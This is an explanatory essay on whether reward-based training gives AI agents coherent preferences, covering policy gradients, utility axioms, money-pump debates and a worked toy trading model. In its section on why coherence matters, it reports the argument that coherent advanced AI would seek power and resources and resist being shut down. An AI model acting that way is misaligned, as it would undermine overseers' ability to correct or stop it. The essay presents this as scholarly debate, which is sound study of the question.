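# Whether rewarding outcomes trains AI agents to have coherent preferences

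## Rewards, policies and coherent preferences

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, attempts a task many times, and a scoring rule gives each attempt a numerical score. The training procedure then adjusts the program to make high-scoring behavior more common. Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models that write software, browse the web and carry out long projects with little supervision.

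Decision theorists, who study rational choice, call an agent coherent when its choices fit together well enough to count as the pursuit of one consistent objective. An agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples is not coherent, and a trader could in principle charge it a little for each swap around that cycle. Training that penalizes losses seems like it should remove such preferences, but researchers disagree about whether it does.

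### How a test result changes a policy

An agent that repairs software receives a description of a bug and a copy of the code, and it can open files, edit them and run commands until it submits a fix. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained such an agent in *SWE-Master*. Its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, is a language model with 32 billion parameters. The situation is everything that has happened so far in the attempt, and an action is a stretch of written reasoning plus a command. A trajectory is one complete attempt, from bug report to submission. *Part 1* of OpenAI's course on reinforcement learning defines the return as the total reward that a trajectory earns.

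Song and colleagues gave a reward of 1 if the repaired code passed every test and 0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward because it depends on how the trajectory turns out, not on how closely each step matches an expert's example. The policy is trained to raise the expected return, which is the average reward across the attempts it would make on the training distribution (the set of training bugs and how often each appears).

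When tests determine the reward, designers still have to choose how to score a program that passes only some of them. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares the all-or-nothing reward with one equal to the fraction of tests passed. A program that passes nine out of ten tests earns 0 under the first and 0.9 under the second.

The usual way to turn returns into learning is a policy-gradient update. Write θ for the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behavior. Each attempt then contributes a small change:

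θ ← θ + α · (R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability the policy gave the action it took at step t, given the history hₜ up to then. Moving the parameters along the gradient, ∇ log π, makes that action more likely. R is the return, b is a baseline (roughly, the return to expect on this task), and α is a small step size. The update makes every action in the attempt more likely if the return was above the baseline, and less likely if it was below.

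OpenAI's *Part 3* derives the formula. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. The environment's probabilities don't depend on θ, so they drop out of the gradient. The trainer therefore needs only attempts and their returns, not a theory of how the code or the tests work.

Song and colleagues ran four attempts at each bug and weighted each attempt by its return minus a baseline, the average return of the other three. If one attempt passes and three fail, the successful attempt gets a weight of 1 − 0 = 1, and each failure gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. If all four attempts earn the same return, every weight is zero, so the attempts at that bug don't change the policy.

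The Stanford course notes *Policy Gradients* point out that the formula may credit the same return to many earlier actions that had nothing to do with the result. The formula also has no term for consistency between the agent's choices in different tasks, and only differences in return change the parameters. Tasks are linked through the network, because the same parameters produce the agent's behavior in all of them. A change that increases the return on one bug can therefore alter the agent's choices on bugs it has never seen.

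A bad habit can also persist when it lowers an agent's reward. Early in training, Song and colleagues' agent sometimes got stuck writing and rewriting its own tests without ever submitting a fix. About 20 percent of attempts ran out of budget and received no reward, although roughly a quarter of those already contained a working fix. The average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed. The researchers solved the problem by submitting unfinished work automatically and giving it half the full reward if it passed.

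Before reinforcement learning, the agent had learned to imitate stronger models from about 60,000 of their successful attempts, and it could already fix 57.8 percent of the bugs in a standard benchmark. Reinforcement learning raised that to 61.4 percent. Much of such an agent's behavior, consistent or not, predates any outcome reward.

### What makes choices coherent

In ordinary speech, a preference is something a person feels or judges. Most philosophers keep to that sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), while a view popular among economists treats a preference as only a disposition to choose. The economists' sense is more workable for trained networks because we can observe only their choices. In this sense, an agent prefers A to B if it reliably takes A when it could have either. Brown and Young (2026) measured preferences this way in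 *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They put small maze-running agents in mazes with two objects, a hundred times per pair, and counted how often each agent reached each object first.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s when a whole set of preferences hangs together. The options in their theory are lotteries, meaning outcomes with known probabilities, and a sure thing counts as a lottery too. They set four conditions, or axioms:

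- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks B between A and C, there is some gamble between A and C that it finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.

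Their theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function assigns each outcome a number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Suppose a coding agent is indifferent between a certain partial fix and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of a complete fix and a 1/4 chance of no fix. If the complete fix has utility 1 and no fix has utility 0, the partial fix must have utility 0.75. Only the zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary.

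The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that an agent can have incomplete preferences even if it always has to pick something, because it may pick arbitrarily between two options without being indifferent between them. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to one option would make it choose that option, whereas an agent with a gap in its preferences might still pick either.

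Coherence also doesn't determine an agent's objective. Suppose an agent can choose either a safe patch that passes nine of ten tests or a risky rewrite that has an even chance of passing all ten or none. An agent that maximizes a reward given only for passing every test takes the rewrite (0.5 expected reward versus 0), while one that maximizes the pass rate takes the patch (0.9 versus 0.5). Both agents are coherent. More generally, Andrews (2026) argues in *Revealed Rationality* that an agent can satisfy every axiom of expected utility and still have terrible beliefs and terrible aims.

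Incoherence, however, can leave an agent worse off. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy would give the agent a result it prefers, whatever happens. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it started with but less money. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's stated probabilities, that together are certain to lose money. For example, a forecaster who gives both rain and no rain a 60 percent chance will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $1.20 and pay $1 in total, so the forecaster loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

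### Two answers

One argument that training produces coherence is that it removes exploitable inconsistencies in general. An agent that follows dominated strategies gives up something it could have had, so enough pressure for results should eliminate those strategies, even in situations the training never covered. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, makes a version of this argument for very capable machines in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Such a machine might still make circular choices where avoiding them is too hard to compute, but humans could not spot those choices either, so they may as well treat the machine as if its preferences were coherent. This claim is about capability rather than any particular training method, so it applies to training for outcomes only if that training is what makes the machine generally capable.

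The rival answer is that training removes inconsistency only where it lowers reward during training. Suppose the coding agent picks library X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. If all three libraries pass the tests, the returns are equal, so training doesn't push the agent to break the cycle. A trader who charged for each switch could exploit the agent, but the training tasks include no such trader. If the agent instead trains on projects in which it keeps swapping libraries until it runs out of steps, the cycle lowers its reward and training can remove it.

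AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, lists the conditions for the threat of losses to make an agent change its own preferences. The agent would have to detect its inconsistency, face a loss large enough to matter, be motivated by that loss, and be able to alter its preferences. Reinforcement learning removes some of these conditions, because the training procedure changes the preferences and the agent doesn't need to notice anything. But the loss must still appear as a lower return in some attempts than in others.

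The disagreement is therefore about situations outside the training distribution, where Brown and Young's maze results fit neither side's view neatly. They trained each agent to reach one particular object, such as a red cross, or two such objects in successive stages. Then they tested it on 276 pairs of objects, some with shapes and colors it had not encountered in training. The reward did not determine which object to choose in these pairs. Yet when they fitted a single score for each object using three quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the rest.

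The agents' preferences were therefore consistent even though training never penalized an inconsistent choice between two objects. This makes it hard to argue that training removed inconsistencies. More likely, the agents were responding to visual features, shape more than color, and a network that roughly adds up the appeal of features will rank most objects consistently without being trained to. Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training survived the second, even when they weren't useful for the second goal. The narrower answer predicts this for preferences that don't reduce reward.

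### Reward, behavior and internal goals

"Coherent" can describe the reward function, the trained policy's behavior, or any goals represented inside the network. Much confusion comes from switching between these uses.

A reward function that gives every trajectory one number defines coherent preferences if lotteries over trajectories are ranked by their average return, because that ranking satisfies all four axioms. A judge who compares answers in pairs may violate the axioms by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a reward can express any preferences that satisfy the four axioms if it may depend on the entire history. If the reward may depend only on the latest step, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, about how putting the same step in front of two outcomes scales the preference between them.

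Training an agent on a perfectly consistent reward doesn't necessarily make its behavior coherent. It can still produce the agent whose choices between libraries form a cycle, as long as the cycle never lowered the agent's score during training.

An agent's internal goals are even further removed from the reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that it is a mistake to read the reward function as a statement of what the trained agent values. Rewarding an agent for picking up trash strengthens the computations that recognize trash, seek it out and put it away. It does not teach the agent how good each clean room is, and Turner does not expect the agent to value reward itself above all. A network could also have conflicting goals and still behave consistently on tasks where those goals don't conflict. In *Math for AI safety* (2026), the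 mathematician Lionel Levine asks colleagues for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure. Until someone supplies them, most of the evidence will concern behavior.

People care whether AI agents have coherent preferences mainly because the answer could help them predict how those agents will behave. The usual argument, as Thornley sets it out, is that agents that do not maximize expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies, and that sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue such strategies, so it will maximize expected utility. Writers who accept this argument often predict that such systems will seek power and resources and resist being shut down. According to Harris's summary, the philosopher Adam Bales denies that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and that anyone could predict the behavior of an agent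 that did maximize it.

AI Impacts takes the middle position that there is some pressure toward coherence, but that it may often be too weak to matter. In reinforcement learning, at least, one can calculate this pressure as the return that an inconsistent agent loses, compared with a consistent one, on the tasks it actually trains on.

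## What money-pump arguments prove about agents

In a money-pump argument, an agent with fixed preferences deals with a trader who knows those preferences, and the cost of inconsistency is what the trader can take from the agent. The argument doesn't involve training. Writers on AI risk have used money-pump arguments to make a prediction about advanced AI, and much of the dispute about coherence is over how much of that prediction the arguments support.

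### A pump for circular preferences

Suppose the earlier agent, which prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples, will pay a cent to get the fruit it prefers. It starts with an apple and a dollar. The trader offers one swap at a time and charges a cent for each.

| Swap | Why the agent accepts | Fruit it now has | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | Apple | $1.00 |
| Apple for quince | It prefers quinces to apples | Quince | $0.99 |
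| Quince for pear | It prefers pears to quinces | Pear | $0.98 |
| Pear for apple | It prefers apples to pears | Apple | $0.97 |

The agent has its apple back and is three cents poorer. After 33 rounds it has the apple and one cent, and one more swap leaves it with a quince and no money.

A money pump works only if the agent will pay something for what it prefers. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) explicitly assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and so would give up some amount, perhaps tiny, to get it. Without that assumption, an agent could avoid being pumped by never paying for anything.

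### From pumps to a prediction about AI

In 2007 and 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro sketched the argument that capable AI will maximize expected utility, and Yudkowsky developed it. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Bales breaks the argument into two steps. First, an agent that violates any of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms will accept some series of trades that guarantees it a loss. Second, highly capable AI will not accept such trades.

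Early versions supported the second step by arguing that an AI that found it could be exploited would have a reason to rewrite itself, and that because it is made of code, it could do so more easily than a person could. Bales doubts that we should expect this, and argues instead that developers will put enormous effort into making AI competent and will keep the systems that work best, and that AI itself will help with the work. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this effort should tend to remove exploitability.

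Thornley challenged the first step in *There are no coherence theorems* (February 2023). Many writers had treated that step as a mathematical result, so Thornley went through the theorems they cited. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links the axioms to expected utility, but not to losses. It implies that no utility function represents the fruit agent's preferences, but we learned that someone could take the agent's money only by working through the trades. Savage's theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given, doesn't imply that an agent who violates its axioms can lose money either.

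Dutch book arguments also involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. An agent could assign coherent probabilities to rain and still prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples.

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated policies. By the theorem, a policy that specifies an action for each possible observation is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a nonzero probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent without such preferences would be dominated.

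The first step therefore depends only on the money-pump arguments themselves, which have to support each axiom separately. These arguments make assumptions about what the agent knows and how it chooses, and Thornley thinks one of those assumptions is probably false of advanced AI.

### A pump for incomplete preferences

Thornley's main target is completeness, the axiom that rules out gaps in an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent owns a Fabergé egg and a dollar, which together we call A+. Let A be the egg alone and B be the agent's long-lost wedding album. The agent prefers A+ to A but has a gap between B and each of them, so adding the dollar to the egg doesn't make the agent prefer it to the album.

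The trader first offers the album for the egg and the dollar. The agent doesn't prefer what it has, so it may accept. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album, and again the agent may accept. It now has only the egg (A), when it could have kept the egg and the dollar (A+).

This pump is weaker than the fruit pump because the agent's preferences don't require it to accept either swap. If it tosses a coin each time, it keeps A+ half the time, ends up with the album a quarter of the time, and loses the dollar for nothing in the remaining quarter. The trader also takes a risk, since the agent might accept the album and then stop.

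Thornley's agent can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. When it accepts the album, it turns down A+. The egg alone is worse than A+, so the agent refuses the second swap and keeps the album. By its own preferences it hasn't lost anything, because it doesn't prefer A+ to the album.

Thornley argues that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming. Suppose the agent passed up X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule would force a choice against its preferences only if it forbade Y, because Y is worse than X, and left only Z, which the agent likes less than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would be worse than X too. An agent that looked ahead would have seen that both options were worse than X and would have taken X.

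An agent that doesn't know what it will be offered later might turn down X and then be offered only worse options. Thornley would blame that loss on the agent's ignorance, not its preferences.

One commenter on the post argued that an agent with a gap and this rule differs only slightly from one that maximizes expected utility. Thornley agreed about an agent with a single gap, but replied that an agent could have any number of gaps and behave quite differently. Thornley also allowed that people trying to build the most powerful agent they can may well end up with something close to an expected utility maximizer. But Thornley rejected the claim that the threat of money pumps would turn a powerful agent into an expected utility maximizer if it didn't start out as one.

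### Circular and merely intransitive preferences

Other readers tried to supply the missing theorem. One proposed to get transitivity by charging the agent a penny for each trade around a circle, and completeness by swapping goods the agent can't compare, in whichever direction advances the money pump. Adding the complete class theorem would then give a coherence theorem and make Thornley's title false. Thornley replied that the rule about options already turned down blocks the swaps, and that the commenter had mistaken acyclicity for transitivity. Acyclicity means only that an agent's strict preferences never form a circle.

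An example from Gustafsson shows the difference. Someone who cares only about taste can't tell coffee with one lump of sugar from coffee with two, or two lumps from three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. This person is therefore indifferent between one and two, and between two and three. These preferences contain no cycle of strict preferences, but they violate the transitivity axiom, which also covers indifference. It requires that if one lump is at least as good as two, and two at least as good as three, then one is at least as good as three. The fruit trader couldn't run a money pump on this person, who won't pay to switch between cups that taste the same.

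Decision theorists were familiar with this point. In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) observed that the classic money pump is not enough to defend transitivity because it covers only cycles of strict preference.

A commenter on Thornley's post then found a money pump for one kind of intransitivity that isn't circular. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. It starts with C, pays a dollar for B, and pays another dollar for A. The trader offers it a dollar to take C back, and it accepts because any bonus is enough to sway an indifferent agent. The agent has C again and is a dollar poorer. The reply was that this fails if the agent has a preferential gap between A and C instead, since a dollar might not be enough to make it prefer C.

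The next attempt dealt with the gap by starting from a choice between A and C. An agent with a gap will sometimes take C, pay a penny to move up to B, and pay another to move up to A. It ends up with A and two pennies less than if it had taken A at the start. But an agent that knows about the later trades will foresee that taking C leads to A minus two pennies, so it takes A.

Another commenter proved a small theorem about an agent that can put a price, positive or negative, on switching from any possible world to any other. The theorem assumes that no round trip has a positive total price, so nobody can pump the agent. It shows that if the agent would pay to move from a first world to a second, and from the second to a third, it must demand payment to move from the third back to the first. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences. The commenter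 acknowledged that the set-up assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every switch. They ended up agreeing about the mathematics and disagreeing mainly about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had just left an assumption unstated.

Gustafsson has a way to extend the pump to the coffee drinker. The trick is to offer gambles in place of cups, with the weather deciding how many lumps the drinker gets:

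| Gamble | Sun | Cloud | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |
| Q | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| R | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |

P is better than Q if the sun shines, since it gives three lumps instead of one. In the other two columns the drinker can't taste the difference. So P is sometimes better than Q and never worse, and the drinker should prefer it. In the same way, Q beats R because of the rain column, and R beats P because of the cloud column. The drinker's preferences over gambles now form a circle, and a trader can pump the drinker as before.

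This argument assumes that the drinker follows a dominance principle, preferring any gamble that is at least as good as the alternative in every case and better in some. If the drinker has a gap between two outcomes instead of being indifferent, neither outcome is at least as good as the other, so the principle doesn't apply. Gustafsson therefore has to establish completeness first, which makes his case for transitivity depend on the disputed pump for completeness.

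### Foresight and memory

Foresight also defeats the fruit pump in its original form. Suppose the agent knows that the trader will offer exactly three swaps. It can work out that if it accepts the pear, it will then pay for the apple and be left with an apple and 97 cents. It would rather keep the quince and 99 cents. So it makes the first swap, refuses the second, and ends up with something it prefers to what it had at the start.

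Gustafsson accepts this and constructs a pump that works because the agent looks ahead. The agent again has an apple and a dollar. The trader offers to go away for a cent. If the agent refuses, it will get a chance to swap its apple for a pear, and if it refuses that, a chance to swap the apple for a quince. Both swaps are free.

The agent reasons backward. At the last offer it would take the quince, because it prefers quinces to apples. So at the pear offer it is choosing between a pear and a quince, and it would take the pear. Its first choice is then between an apple with 99 cents and a pear with a dollar. It prefers apples to pears by more than a cent, so it pays. It could have kept both the apple and the dollar by refusing every offer. With more rounds and slightly stronger assumptions about the agent's preferences, Gustafsson can make it pay more than a million dollars.

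The agent could decide to refuse every offer and stick to that decision, but at the last offer it would have to turn down a quince that it prefers to its apple. Gustafsson considers several ways of making sense of such resolve and rejects them all. In one, adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences so that it no longer wants the quince. Gustafsson counts this as a success for money-pump arguments, since the agent avoids the money pump only by giving up its circular preferences.

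These arguments assume what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, which means that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach, not on the ones it has passed up. An agent that meets this condition can plan ahead but chooses as though it had no memory. The online post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* questions this assumption but does not conclude that circular preferences are acceptable.

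For circular preferences, memory alone doesn't help, because the agent still has to refuse something it wants. It makes much more difference to an agent with gaps. Gustafsson's strongest pump against such an agent can be run with the egg and the album. The agent starts with the egg, and each offer comes only if it refused the one before:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
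4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

None of these sums is large enough to make the agent prefer the egg to the album or the album to the egg. At offer 4, the agent might accept or refuse. Refusing the free album at offer 3 therefore risks paying $1 for the same album later, and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to the album, so a cautious agent accepts it. That makes offer 2 a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and the agent might choose either. Refusing offer 1 therefore risks paying $2 to keep the egg, and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to the egg minus $1. So the cautious agent pays $1 at offer 1 for an egg it already owned.

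Thornley's rule stops this pump too. An agent that follows it won't pay $2 after refusing to pay $1, or pay $1 for the album after refusing it for free. The agent can refuse all four offers and keep the egg, or take the album at offer 3, and it pays nothing either way.

Gustafsson discusses a similar policy, under which an agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. He grants that requiring agents to follow it would block the pump, but objects that nothing could make it irrational to abandon the plan. By offer 4, the free album is no longer available. The agent has no preference between keeping the egg and paying a dollar for the album, and the better deal it once had is a sunk cost.

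That may be right about rationality, but we can't infer from it what an AI system will do. A rule can be useful to an agent even if breaking it wouldn't be irrational. This rule keeps the agent from losing money and never makes it act against its preferences. It requires a record of past offers, but many AI agents have one, including the software-repair agent described earlier. So the money-pump argument against preference gaps gives little reason to expect a capable agent to have complete preferences.

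A larger difference between the two questions is whether it matters how likely an agent is to encounter a money pump. Gustafsson doesn't assume that such an encounter is likely. If a set of preferences would force an agent into irrational behavior in some possible situation, Gustafsson counts the preferences as irrational in every situation, because being rational shouldn't depend on luck. Someone predicting an AI's behavior has to consider the likelihood, because the agent with circular preferences loses its three cents only if the trader comes.

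### Whether capable AI would avoid exploitation

Bales rejects both steps of the argument about AI. The simplest problem with the first step is that no money pump exists for continuity, the axiom that rules out infinitely strong preferences. An agent that violates continuity might refuse to accept any risk of some disaster, however small, in exchange for an ordinary benefit. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of the disaster, and the same to avoid a 1 percent risk, a 0.1 percent risk, or any smaller risk. This looks odd, and Gustafsson regards it as close to exploitation. But the agent gets a smaller chance of disaster for its penny, so it doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss.

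Bales doesn't think this is fatal, since one could drop continuity or keep it as a simplifying assumption. Unlike Thornley, Bales also suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness works when the aim is to model how AI will behave, but doesn't argue the point in detail.

The objections to the second step are more damaging. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many of them decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's preferences can be transitive, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards presumably keep majority voting because circular preferences rarely do them much harm, or because voting has other advantages. Bales offers this only as a suggestive case, and a board is a group, not a single mind. The example does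 show that an organization can succeed under pressure without removing every inconsistency.

A trader can exploit an AI's circular preferences only if the trader knows about them, wants to use them, and has the right goods to offer. For example, a trader who has none of a rare mineral cannot exploit an AI's circular preferences about it. Coherent preferences also do not protect an AI against most of the ways people take advantage of each other in practice, such as fraud, threats or better knowledge of the stock market.

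However, an adversary who got hold of an AI's code might be able to search it for inconsistencies in a way that nobody can search a human mind. An agent can also lose out without any adversary, if ordinary events happen to present it with the wrong choices in the wrong order. Bales mentions both possibilities, but notes that ordinary events would give an agent reason to remove only the inconsistencies those events are likely to expose.

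Removing inconsistencies also takes effort that could go into something else, such as making the AI better at finance. Maximizing expected utility exactly over a detailed model of the world takes more computation than any system could perform, although an approximation may be feasible.

An AI might even have a reason to pass its inconsistencies on to a successor. The fruit agent, for example, prefers quinces to apples. If it designed a successor with the opposite preference, the successor would pay to have an apple instead of a quince. The fruit agent would see this as spending money to make things worse.

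Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits, and proposes a weaker claim. On this claim, efforts to make AI capable will push it toward behavior that others can't exploit, particularly in situations it is likely to encounter, and most of all where exploitation is a serious risk. Bales leaves open how close this brings AI to maximizing expected utility.

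The weaker claim survives the objections in this section because it doesn't require every violation of the axioms to lead to a loss. It gives an agent a reason to avoid the guaranteed losses it will actually face. But an agent can have a reason to avoid a loss without being disposed to avoid it, and money-pump arguments don't explain how agents acquire their dispositions. Bales comes closest to an explanation, suggesting in a footnote that because developers currently shape AI in training environments, we might expect it to approximate expected utility maximization in similar environments.

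## A worked training run: which inconsistencies cost reward

Money-pump arguments are about what someone could take from an agent whose preferences stay fixed. Training changes the preferences, and differences in return determine how. This section uses a trading agent simple enough to work out by hand, called the toy trader, to show when those differences tend to weaken a circular preference. The dealer is whoever makes offers to the toy trader.

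### A losing swap that training never offers

The toy trader always holds one of three goods. Its reward at the end of an episode is 14 for holding A, 12 for B or 10 for C, minus 1 for each swap it made. The trader starts every training episode with C. The dealer offers B for C and, if the trader accepts, offers A for B.

| What the trader does | Final holding | Swaps | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
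| Refuses the first offer | C | 0 | 10 |
| Accepts the first, refuses the second | B | 1 | 11 |
| Accepts both | A | 2 | 12 |

Write q₁ and q₂ for the trader's chances of accepting the first and second offers. Its expected return is

J = 10 + q₁ + q₁q₂

The gradient with respect to q₁ is 1 + q₂, and the gradient with respect to q₂ is q₁. Both are positive as long as the trader sometimes accepts the first offer, so training raises both chances until the trader nearly always ends with A and earns 12.

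Now let p be the chance that the trader would give up A for C, an offer it never gets in training. The formula for J doesn't contain p, so a trader that accepts both training offers earns 12 whether p is 0 or 1. The gradient of J with respect to p is therefore zero, and the reward doesn't push p up or down.

Suppose p happens to be 1, and a dealer makes all three offers after training. The trader pays 1 to turn C into B, 1 to turn B into A, and 1 to turn A back into C. This is the classic money pump, and the trader loses 3 each cycle. A smaller p only slows it down. If p is 0.5, the dealer has to make the third offer twice on average before the trader accepts.

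Anyone can see from the payments that giving up A for C is a mistake. But a policy-gradient update uses only the returns from attempts the trader made, and the trader did not face that choice in any of them.

### Adding the losing swap to training

Suppose that a share e of training episodes start with A, and that the dealer's only offer in them is C for A. A trader that refuses earns 14. One that accepts ends with C and pays for a swap, so it earns 9. The expected return becomes

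J = (1 − e)(10 + q₁ + q₁q₂) + e(14 − 5p)

and the gradient on p is −5e. The pressure against the losing swap is the loss it causes multiplied by how often training offers it. If one episode in ten starts with A, the gradient is −0.5. If one in a thousand does, it is −0.005.

A neural network doesn't usually adjust a probability directly. It adjusts something like the log-odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. The gradient on z is −5e·p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is close to 1, because a trader that nearly always accepts has few refusals to learn from. With a step size of 0.1, and ignoring random variation, bringing p down to 1 percent takes roughly this many updates:

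| Share of episodes that start with A | Starting from p = 0.5 | Starting from p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2,200 | 4,300 |
| 1 in 100 | 22,000 | 43,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 220,000 | 430,000 |
| None | Never | Never |

### When a cycle escapes the penalty

The toy trader's circular preference can survive training in several ways:

- Training never offers one of the swaps, as in the first run.
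- The cycle spans separate episodes. Suppose each episode offers one swap and then ends, and the payments vary: B pays 2 more than C in some episodes, A pays 2 more than B in others, and C pays 2 more than A in the rest. Accepting gains 1 every time, so training creates the cycle. The loss appears only if the trader carries its goods from one episode to the next. A grader with circular judgments can have the same effect.
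- The reward leaves out the cost. If the final holding counts but the fees don't, a trader that goes round the cycle five times and stops at A earns 14, the same as one that goes straight there. Whoever pays the fees bears the loss.
- The losing offer is too rare to outweigh noise.

Suppose the payments also vary randomly between episodes, with a standard deviation of 20, and p stays at 0.5. Each episode that offers the losing swap pushes z down by 1.25 on average (before multiplying by the step size), but the random part of the push has a standard deviation of 10. After ten such episodes, the expected total is −12.5 and the standard deviation is about 32, so the total push is upward, the wrong direction, about a third of the time. After a thousand, the expected total is −1,250 and the standard deviation is about 320, so the total push is almost certainly downward. If only one episode in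 a thousand starts with A, it takes about a million training episodes to get that many.

Many language-model trainers sample several attempts at the same task and compare them, but this doesn't help if every attempt makes the same mistake. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) show that if each attempt succeeds with probability s, all G attempts get the same pass-or-fail result with probability s^G + (1 − s)^G. When that happens, the policy learns nothing from the group. A toy trader that accepts the losing swap 99 percent of the time will refuse it at least once in only about 8 percent of groups of eight. For a set of about 216,000 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44 percent of groups of eight would have identical results.

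### What shared weights change

So far p has had an adjustable number of its own. When the offers share a network's weights, training on two of them can change the response to the third, and which way it changes depends on the network. Here are three tiny networks, each starting with all its numbers at zero and trained until it accepts each of the two original offers 95 percent of the time:

| How the network sets the log-odds of accepting | Chance of giving up A for C |
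|---|---|
| Score of the good offered minus score of the good held | 0.3 percent |
| One number for willingness to trade, the same for every offer | 95 percent |
| The sum of the two | 50 percent |

The first network has to score B well above C and A well above B. This puts C far below A, so the network refuses the losing swap even though that swap never came up in training. The second network learns that trading earns reward, so it accepts the losing swap. In the third, the greater willingness to trade and C's lower relative score cancel exactly if all the numbers are updated with the same step size.

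All three networks earn the same return in training, so the reward doesn't favor any of them. The network's design determines whether the trader ends up with a cycle. Brown and Young's maze agents, which ranked unfamiliar objects consistently, behaved more like the first network.

Sharing can also preserve a cycle that lowers reward. The second network can't accept two offers and refuse the third, because it has only one number to adjust. If it accepts everything, it earns 12 in ordinary episodes and 9 in those that start with A. If it refuses everything, it earns 10 and 14. Accepting everything earns more on average if fewer than two in seven episodes start with A. A large language model is far more able to treat offers differently, but it may still carry over a habit that increases reward in most of its training tasks.

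### Which preferences a reward can express

The toy trader's reward is coherent, so it isn't the source of the cycle. Each swap's reward is the change in the value of the holding, minus the fee. Swapping C for B earns +1, B for A earns +1, and A for C earns −5, so a full cycle earns −3.

Bowling and colleagues use the same idea to turn any preferences that satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms into rewards. The reward for a step is the change in utility when that step is added to the history, so it may depend on everything that has happened so far. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, identify three further conditions, each stronger than the last, that make the reward simpler:

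- Memorylessness: the past doesn't affect how the agent ranks possible futures from its present state. Each step then has a reward and a positive multiplier that applies to everything after it.
- Additivity: the agent can optimize each part of a trajectory without considering the rest. All the multipliers can then equal 1, and the return is a plain sum of rewards.
- Path-obliviousness: only the starting state and the final state matter. The return is then the value of the final state minus the value of the starting state.

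The toy trader's reward meets the additivity condition. It isn't path-oblivious, because the trader pays 3 in fees for a lap that ends where it began. Without the fees, the reward would be path-oblivious and every lap would score zero.

Some reasonable aims fail these conditions. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation in its total enough, it should choose the opposite of what it just received. Its preference between the two options then depends on the past, so the preference isn't memoryless. Including the first reward in the state description solves this problem. A harder case is an agent that maximizes one reward while keeping the expected value of another above a minimum. Mixing a forbidden plan with a safer one can produce a mixture that meets the minimum and reverse the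 agent's preference, which violates independence.

Designers have other ways to specify an objective. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 of them in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* and argued that none is both the most expressive and easy to optimize. But all 17 rank the policies in a given environment completely and transitively.

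A complete ranking can still contain ties. Bowling and colleagues discuss an environment with two states and two policies that differ only in the second state, which neither policy ever reaches. No reward that depends only on the latest step can make one policy better than the other. Bowling and colleagues count the policies as equally good because both produce the same histories. The toy traders with p = 0 and p = 1 are tied in the same way when no episode starts with A.

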